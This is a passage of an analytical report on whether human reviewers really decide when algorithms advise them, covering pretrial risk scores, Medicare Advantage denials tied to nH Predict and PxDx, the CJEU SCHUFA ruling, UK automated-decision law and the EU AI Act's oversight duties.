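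A sceptical judge had little chance to see the scores proved right because, as with refused loans, nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. A score of 4 out of 6 also doesn't show how confident to be about the particular defendant.

Judges could usually disagree with a recommendation with little consequence to themselves, but not always. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Judges evidently gave the same algorithm's advice more weight when they expected voters to notice a mistake.

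Judges answer to voters in some states, and appeals courts can review their stated reasons. The people behind the score are less directly accountable. Northpointe was not a party in *Loomis*, and the officials who decide what level of risk triggers a cash bail recommendation do not have to defend that choice at each hearing.

### The argument for letting the algorithm decide

If most overrides make outcomes worse, one could argue for removing the judge's discretion, based on the purpose of the decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law directs judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and it forbids them to pursue other goals. A decision is then better if it produces less misconduct at the same release rate, or more releases at the same misconduct rate.

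The argument also depends on the algorithm ranking defendants by risk more accurately than most judges. The city's data and a 2018 study of New York by Kleinberg and colleagues support this. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that simple models predicted missed court dates better than judges did and could have reduced both incarceration and racial disparities. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made participants more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm.

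A court could, to some extent, use its own records to identify the judges who override well and reserve overrides for them. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for noise. However, Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to rely on.

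Finally, the argument assumes that a judge's decision has no value apart from its results, or too little to justify the harm. If all these assumptions hold, a court that lets judges override the scores accepts avoidable misconduct or needless detention without enough benefit to justify it. Angelova and colleagues estimate the difference in the mid-Atlantic city at about 300 offences a year.

### What happens to people who stay in jail

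One objection to the evidence that judges rank defendants badly is that researchers can observe misconduct only among people whom a judge released. To say how well the algorithm would have done, they need to know what some of the detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe.

Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the more or less chance assignment of defendants to lenient or strict judges. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show what happens when almost nobody in that group stays in jail. The researchers then extrapolate to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimate depends heavily on this step. Without using the chance assignment, and assuming only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But a more cautious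 version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge still puts that share at 87 percent or more, which makes the result fairly convincing for this city.

The Dane County trial suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to calculate upper and lower limits on how the PSA would have performed alone. Compared with the commissioners, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble without it, and its overall error rate for new violent crime would have been significantly higher. The researchers also tested the language model Llama 3, released in 2024, as a substitute judge, and it too was harsher than the commissioners.

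Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the PSA's actual recommendations. In cases where commissioners saw those recommendations, the PSA recommended cash bail 35 percent of the time and the commissioners imposed it 26 percent of the time. A cut-off that harsh would produce needless bail even if the PSA ranked defendants well. The algorithms also differed in quality. In the mid-Atlantic city, people released against a recommendation to detain had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than people released in line with the advice, a much clearer separation than the PSA achieved in Dane County. An algorithm may therefore rank defendants better than most judges even though adopting its recommendations would make decisions worse.

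### One aim among several

The algorithm's accuracy matters less if it predicts only part of what the judge has to decide. Bradley's opinion in *Loomis* lists deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public as the four purposes of sentencing. A risk score doesn't measure how much punishment someone deserves. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants may have predicted reoffending well but decided that youth mattered more. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports Stevenson and Doleac's estimate of the effects of strictly following the scores: fewer people in prison, slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. The scores' accuracy doesn't determine whether that would have been an improvement. Angelova and colleagues accept this point and limit their method to bail because judges setting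 bail have a single lawful aim.

In bail decisions, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. When Imai and colleagues wrote, New York told judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, while Arizona and Iowa also counted the risk of new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how such choices affect the comparison between commissioners and the PSA in Dane County. For missed court dates, the commissioners outperformed the PSA if one needless imposition of cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For new violent crime, they outperformed it if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below those values, the data did not show which was better.

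A legislature could openly choose how much weight each aim gets and build those weights into an algorithm. That would arguably be more democratic than leaving the choice to whichever judge is on duty. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* finds that outcomes in individualised bail hearings still depend on which magistrate presides. So the fact that there are several aims is a strong objection to letting today's risk scores decide, but not to rules in general.

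Some discretion would remain even if judges could not override the scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion into less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. For instance, a prosecutor's decision about whether to file a violent charge influences the PSA score.

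### A decision-maker who can hear reasons

Even if the algorithm were more accurate and had the right aims, a court would still owe a defendant a decision by someone who can listen to an explanation and change their mind. Suppose a man missed two court dates because he was in hospital. The PSA counts the missed dates but has no input for the reason. His lawyer can tell a judge about the hospital stay, and the judge can ask for proof.

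*Loomis* gives this idea some legal support. Wisconsin defendants have a right to an individualised sentence and a right to review and challenge the information behind it. Bradley wrote that if a score determined the sentence, the right to an individualised sentence would be in doubt. She also quoted the state corrections department, which expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool cannot account for. European law limits some fully automated decisions for related reasons.

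None of this helps the defendant unless the judge listens. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, usually without being asked a question. The prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders provided only perfunctory information. On average, these judges were also less accurate than the algorithm. A court that keeps the judge for the sake of the hearing would have to make the hearing substantive and give the defence lawyer time to find out about the hospital.

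## Health insurers' predictions of how much care a patient needs

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could return to their old habits because they did not work for the people who supplied the risk scores. A health insurer has more control because it chooses the software, employs the clinicians who read the output, sets their targets and pays for the care they approve.

The best-documented example is nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in May 2020. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the public programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and under these plans private insurers provide its benefits for a fixed payment per member. An insurer keeps more of that payment if it covers fewer days of care. Facilities that charge by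 the day earn more from longer stays, so someone has to check whether a longer stay is necessary.

### From the prediction to the coverage decision

nH Predict compares a new patient with earlier ones. Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts its database at about six million patients. Potter is a critic of the industry, but the company's own account of the software is also detailed. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates the length of stay, the patient's likely physical improvement, the amount of therapy and the risk of a return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. Staff can use this to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

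NaviHealth's care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, also use nH Predict's estimate to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's coverage. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only a medical director may deny care, and UnitedHealth Group says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. In early 2026, naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators for these continued-stay reviews and 122 medical directors for all its work.

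The review date matters even if every physician decides independently, because coverage can end only when somebody reviews it. If a patient still needs care and each review has a 5 percent chance of a mistaken denial, the chance of at least one such denial in five reviews is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Software that makes reviews earlier or more frequent can therefore shorten stays without recommending any denial.

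A patient entered a nursing facility in June 2019, and the nH Predict report projected 16.6 days of care. The patient's attorney says naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. The timing suggests that software set the cut-off, but a physician could also have made the decision after examining the patient's records at a review scheduled for that day.

The software's role in admissions is less clear. Insurers usually require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a stay before it begins. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorisation reviews since May 2023 and that medical directors never relied on it to refuse a stay. But notes in a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. The company later said the document was wrong if it implied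 that the algorithm decided admissions.

### What the denial figures show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages obtained from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed the nursing facility requests.

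These figures show that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter, but not that nH Predict was the reason. They cover admissions rather than decisions to end a stay, and the company disputes that the software had any role in refusing admissions. The subcommittee called the data troubling regardless of whether predictive technology or human discretion was the cause.

A different tool provides more direct evidence that software changed clinicians' decisions. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", although clinicians still made the denials. According to the minutes, the additional denials were based on evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model may have corrected mistaken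 approvals, but the minutes do not show that the additional denials were right.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. Potter explains that the 90 percent is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. This share may overstate the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If both figures are right, appeals reversed about 2 in 1,000 denials and provide little evidence about whether the other 998 were correct.

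Federal auditors have better data, though it also concerns admissions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 percent of admissions to nursing facilities. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the refusals appealed. The insurers therefore reversed at least 17 of every 100 refusals. naviHealth processed half of all the requests and refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent when insurers processed requests themselves. Of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed, insurers reversed 97 percent. For UnitedHealth's own refusals, the figure was 99.7 percent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage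 post-acute care denials*.

Some denials may have been reversed because of new paperwork rather than a different judgment of the same facts. Still, when appeals succeed this often, the first clinician's approval of a denial is weak evidence that the patient did not need the care.

### Lawsuits over who made the decision

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians.

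In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived rest on the company's contract with its members. Plan documents stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. UnitedHealth Group says physicians made every denial. If the evidence shows that they signed the denials but had little freedom to decide otherwise, the court may have to define what counts as making a decision.

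That question affected what evidence the plaintiffs could demand. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to hand over records from its internal AI Review Board, but not the software's source code or data. The order did not rule on whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

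The case has moved slowly since then. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, filed in August 2026, called the central allegation false. By then, neither side had questioned witnesses under oath about the facts or filed arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The court's *Minute Entry* of 1 September allowed a new defence, based on the government's approval of the plans' rates, and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. At the end of September, Potter reported that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faced a similar class action and that Cigna was still fighting a separate case.

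### How an employer can make a prediction binding

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a STAT report that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected. Potter adds that the target dated from 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The company has said the tool is only a guide. The Senate subcommittee cites press reports of the target rather than its own documents, so the target is a well-known allegation that no court has tested.

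The pressure such a target creates depends on whom it measures. Suppose one coordinator has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. One percent of the 830-day total is 8.3 days, so a single patient who needs nine extra days would exceed that margin. If the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days, the total will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 57 days (8 × √50), or nearly 7 percent. A coordinator who followed each patient's needs would then land within 1 percent of the predicted total only about 12 percent of the time.

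Across 5,000 patients, the figure is about 86 percent under the same assumptions. A 1 percent target could therefore be a sensible check on the software's accuracy for a whole company, but when applied to one employee, it mostly rewards adjusting patients' stays to fit the prediction.

Such a target can also reverse the effect of the formal rules. The rules make approval easier than denial, because a coordinator can approve more days alone but has to involve a physician to deny them. But if extra days count against the coordinator's performance, referring the case to a physician becomes safer. Disciplining even a few coordinators adds to the pressure, because the others notice.

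UnitedHealth Group argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. It also offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Such documents could rule out one kind of pressure on the directors, but coordinators choose which cases the directors see and when, so pressure on coordinators can change outcomes too. Elkins ordered the company to produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and for the medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations.

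A 2022 CVS email about reducing "unnecessary" referrals to physicians linked the success of that effort to how often the physicians denied the cases they received. The subcommittee warned that this could increase pressure on physicians to deny cases. Under such a measure, approving a case makes its referral look unnecessary.

Managers can also limit the time reviewers have for each case. In 2019, CVS projected that requests to approve procedures in the division that handled Medicare Advantage would grow by 16 percent while the clinical review team shrank from 242 people to 220, which would mean about 28 percent more requests per reviewer. CVS was also planning automatic approvals, which may have absorbed some of the extra work, so reviewers may not have had less time for difficult cases. But a reviewer who runs short of time has to rely on whatever summary or recommendation is in the file.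 CVS reviewers could see the software's output, although the company says it did not direct them to use it.

Extra paperwork for exceptions can have a similar effect, as it did for the loan officer. Employers can also make denials easier to write. Humana gave its reviewers templates for explaining decisions, and a lead medical director called changes to two of them "important for denial purposes". In 2021 training sessions, Humana stressed the high cost of long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs. Its denial rate for those hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022. The subcommittee had no evidence of how much Humana used predictive technology in denials, so ordinary management may have been enough to influence physicians' decisions.

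### A second of a physician's time

Cigna's PxDx system automates a simpler comparison, checking whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the conditions for which Cigna covers the test or procedure, and sets aside claims that do not match. According to the complaint that Potter summarises, physicians could then deny these claims in batches, at about one a second. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which first described the system in 2023, reported that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

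At the reported 1.2 seconds per claim, physicians would spend 100 hours on 300,000 claims. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. Nobody can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the physicians were approving the system's output without judging individual cases.

Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also says the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict, although the patient may still have to pay the bill. Matching two codes may not need a physician. If so, Cigna could reasonably automate the decision, but it should then say that software makes it and take responsibility for the rule.

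### What the signature proves

A physician's signature shows who decided only if the physician could realistically have refused to sign. If an insurer requires a signature on every denial, the signature will be there whether the physician studied the chart for twenty minutes or approved a batch of denials. The subcommittee accepted that the insurers' statements about human reviewers might be true "as a technical matter," but it found signs that reviewers were pressured to follow the software.

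An auditor could start by checking how long reviewers had each file open and how often they departed from the prediction in either direction. Denials clustered around the predicted discharge date would suggest that reviewers were following the prediction, but they might cluster there only because naviHealth scheduled reviews for that date. A better test would be to move some review dates at random by a few days and hide the prediction from some reviewers. If similar patients kept their coverage more often when reviewers could not see the prediction, the prediction was influencing the decision.

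At naviHealth, medical directors have the formal authority to deny care. If reports of targets and discipline are accurate, the managers who set the targets hold much of the effective authority. The treating physician, who could face a malpractice claim after an unsafe discharge, can recommend more days but cannot make the insurer pay for them. So far, UnitedHealth has had to answer as a company, in court and to Congress. Patients are the first to be harmed by a wrong denial, since they have to appeal, pay or leave.

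### Rules that reserve the decision to a clinician

Federal and state rules now require a clinician to take part in these decisions. They differ in how much they demand of the reviewer.

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Medicare Advantage rule, in force since 2024 | Apply Medicare's coverage criteria to the individual patient | Whether the file identifies the criterion the patient failed and the evidence for it |
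| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since 2025 | Decide medical necessity as a licensed physician or other competent clinician, using the patient's own history and circumstances | The software, its written policies and whether the reviewer used the patient's records |
| Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | Review each medical-necessity denial individually, as a medical director using independent judgement | Records of which files the director opened and for how long |
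| Medicare's WISeR model, running since January 2026 | Make any recommendation against payment as a clinician with relevant expertise | Samples of refusals, reread by independent clinicians |

The federal rule allows an insurer to refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in a February 2024 memo that AI may "assist" in predicting a length of stay but that the decision must be based on the patient's circumstances. The subcommittee pointed out that CMS did not explain in the memo how a company should keep the prediction from influencing the person who assesses those circumstances.

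California's law is more specific about software, which may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity or base its determination solely on group data. A prediction drawn from similar patients is group data, so a coverage decision based only on nH Predict's estimate would break that rule. But "solely" is a weak limit, because a reviewer can open the chart, find nothing that rules out discharge and follow the prediction. State regulators are at least allowed to inspect the software.

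Maryland has similar provisions. Texas goes further and prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision even in part, though it is unclear whether choosing the review date would count. State laws like these offer little help to patients such as Lokken because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

Neither the federal rule nor California's law sets a minimum time per review or bans performance targets tied to a prediction. An insurer could therefore meet the requirement for a clinician's decision while its managers kept much of the effective authority. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes letters from the two senators to the three largest insurers. The senators asked for any policies that prevent predictive technology from "unduly influencing"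 clinicians, and for the number of patients who won an appeal only to receive another notice ending their coverage. The insurers had until 28 July 2026 to reply.

Regulators also need figures for each type of care. UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate did not show the increase in refusals of post-acute care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024. Both the subcommittee and the inspector general recommended collecting more detailed data. Physicians already reread some denied requests in CMS audits. These reviews can show whether a denial was correct, but not whether the original physician decided independently.

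WISeR extends prior authorisation to traditional Medicare, which rarely used it before. In six states, technology companies use AI to review requests for a limited set of services, including skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. A clinician must make any recommendation to refuse payment. Doctors and hospitals can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician, and CMS can audit the companies' decisions. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. They therefore have a financial reason to pressure the clinicians whose independent judgement is supposed to be the safeguard.

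## The SCHUFA ruling and laws that require a human decision

American rules for health insurers reserve certain denials for a clinician. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and it covers many more kinds of decision, including loans. A company might argue that the restriction doesn't apply if a person acts on the software's output. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, made a version of this argument when it told a woman that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

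### A credit score that counted as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who share certain characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether computing the score was itself an automated decision.

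The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that the CJEU had never interpreted the article before.

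In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, a term the judges read broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision had to be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was. Third, it had to affect OQ significantly. The judges thought it did, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

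The judges placed the decision at the scoring stage, where no human was involved, and considered the bank's behaviour only to establish how much the score mattered. They did not ask whether a bank employee had really thought about OQ's application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that a human at the bank made no difference if the bank followed the score almost every time.

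The judges also reasoned from the purpose of the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation to OQ. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it didn't have the details, so OQ would be left without an explanation from either company.

After the ruling, SCHUFA could still legally produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a German law on the use of scores. It doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, partly because the law regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies create them. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

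The lender had formal authority over OQ's loan. SCHUFA held much of the effective authority, although the lender chose to rely on its score. SCHUFA had presented itself as an adviser, but the ruling allows people in OQ's position to hold it accountable as a decision-maker.

### Two lenders with the same score

Suppose a credit agency gives the same low score to 1,000 applicants at each of two lenders. The first lender refuses 970 of its applicants. The second has its staff check payslips and existing debts, and refuses 600.

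At the first lender, the score plays the "determining role" that the CJEU described, so the agency is making automated decisions and needs a legal basis for them. At the second, 400 people with the same score got their loans, so the agency's calculation is probably only preparation for a decision by the lender's staff. The judges named no percentage, so a lender that refused 850 applicants with that score would be hard to classify.

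The agency did the same thing for both lenders, but it may owe an explanation only to the first lender's applicants. Its legal position depends on how lenders use its score, which it may not know. It also depends on how accurate the score is. Lenders have more reason to follow an accurate score, so an agency could legally become a decision-maker just by improving its model.

The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of the score's influence. The first lender's staff might have refused 940 of the 1,000 applicants without seeing the score, because most had unpaid debts on file. The score would then account for only about 30 refusals. If the staff would have refused only 500 without it, the score accounts for about 470. A court that sees only the 97 percent rate can't tell which happened. A simple test based on the rate still has some merit, because an applicant has little chance of proving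 what a bank employee would have done without the score.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to the loan officer with the bakery's application if the bank built its own software. The CJEU worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved: the applicant, the agency and the bank. A bank that computes its own score has the details of the score and makes the decision, so it can't shift responsibility to another party. A court could then concentrate on whether the officer's involvement was real.

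### What makes human involvement meaningful

The GDPR does not define how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The loan officer is competent, but the other two requirements are harder to meet. The bank requires a second signature, so the officer can start the process but can't approve the loan alone. With three hundred applications a day, the officer also has no time to consider all the relevant data. An insurer's physician who signed denials at a rate of about one a second would plainly fail. These requirements concern the reviewer's working conditions, so an organisation cannot satisfy them just by adding a signature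 to the form.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C contains the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

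The main difference is that EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, while British law now generally permits them if the organisation provides the required safeguards, except where the decisions use sensitive data. Since 5 February 2026, people in Britain have had the right to receive information about such a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

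These safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. A British applicant whose file an officer read for ten minutes could therefore have fewer rights under Article 22C than one whose file nobody read. That makes sense if the officer gave the applicant a fair hearing, but less sense if the officer read the file carefully and had no way of knowing that the score was unreliable. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

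### The older duty to find things out

Huq argues that, for public authorities, a rule from a 1970s school dispute fills part of this gap. The newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its selective grammar schools and drop an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to choose pupils for the coming year, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the approved plan.

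The order was unlawful. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. That question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

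Suppose a benefits official receives a software warning that a claim is probably fraudulent. The Tameside duty requires reasonable inquiries into the claim. Huq thinks that if the warning materially influences the decision, the public authority must also inquire into whether the software is suitable for this kind of claim and how reliable it is. How far these inquiries must go depends on the law under which the official acts and on how heavily the official relies on the software. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* gives councils similar advice, warning of trouble for an authority that cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

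One attraction of Huq's argument is that the duty to inquire would grow with the software's effective authority, whereas the rules on automated decisions either apply or don't, depending on whether a human was meaningfully involved. An official who mostly follows a fraud score would need to know much more about it than one who uses it to decide which file to open first.

However, the duty is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that what to investigate is mainly up to the authority. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that relevant information matters more when an authority has wide discretion.

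Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, the system's reliability may be so central that ignoring it makes the decision irrational. That seems right for an authority that never asked whether its software worked. But an authority that had read the supplier's own test results and found them reassuring would probably pass, even if an independent test would have exposed serious faults. It would be less likely to pass the stricter review Craig suggests.

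The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* attached warnings to the COMPAS score to tell judges about its weaknesses. The Tameside duty would require the authority to look for the weaknesses itself. A single official can't validate a statistical model, so in practice the authority would have to validate it once and give the results to its officials. The duty binds only public bodies, so it would not have helped OQ against a private lender.

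### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. It bans some practices and sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk system. Article 14 governs providers, the companies that develop these systems, and Article 26 governs deployers, the organisations that use them.

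Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to the loan officer.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
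| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knowing that the software has no data on the supermarket contract |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Seeing how often colleagues followed advice that proved wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a 31 percent chance of default describes similar businesses |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Being able to depart from "decline" |
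| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Halting it if a fault makes it refuse everyone |

The second item mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that inform or recommend decisions people make. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this will achieve much. They argue that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, design and context. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the bank using the system decides how many files each officer gets.

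Awareness may not be enough anyway. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert knew that an alert alone was insufficient.

Article 26 addresses some of the context. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. "Authority" is the most useful word, because an overseer who risks discipline for disagreeing arguably doesn't have it. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It sets no maximum caseload, and a bank could dispute whether "support" includes enough time. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions. The logs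 could help a regulator find out how often anyone departs from the system's advice.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would miss a false match 20 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 4 percent of the time. But they may make the same mistake if they see the same blurry image and high match score. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. The rule also has a large exception, since EU or national law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where the check is deemed disproportionate.

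### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: limits on solely automated decisions | Applies, since May 2018 |
| UK Article 22C: safeguards for solely automated decisions | Applies, since 5 February 2026 |
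| Tameside duty of UK public authorities to inquire | Applies; Huq argues that it extends to the AI system itself |
| AI Act Article 4: support for staff's knowledge of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

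The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the delay occurred because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers, but providers cannot yet use this presumption to show that their oversight design is good enough.

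The amending law also softened Article 4, which had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern sexual imagery, not oversight.

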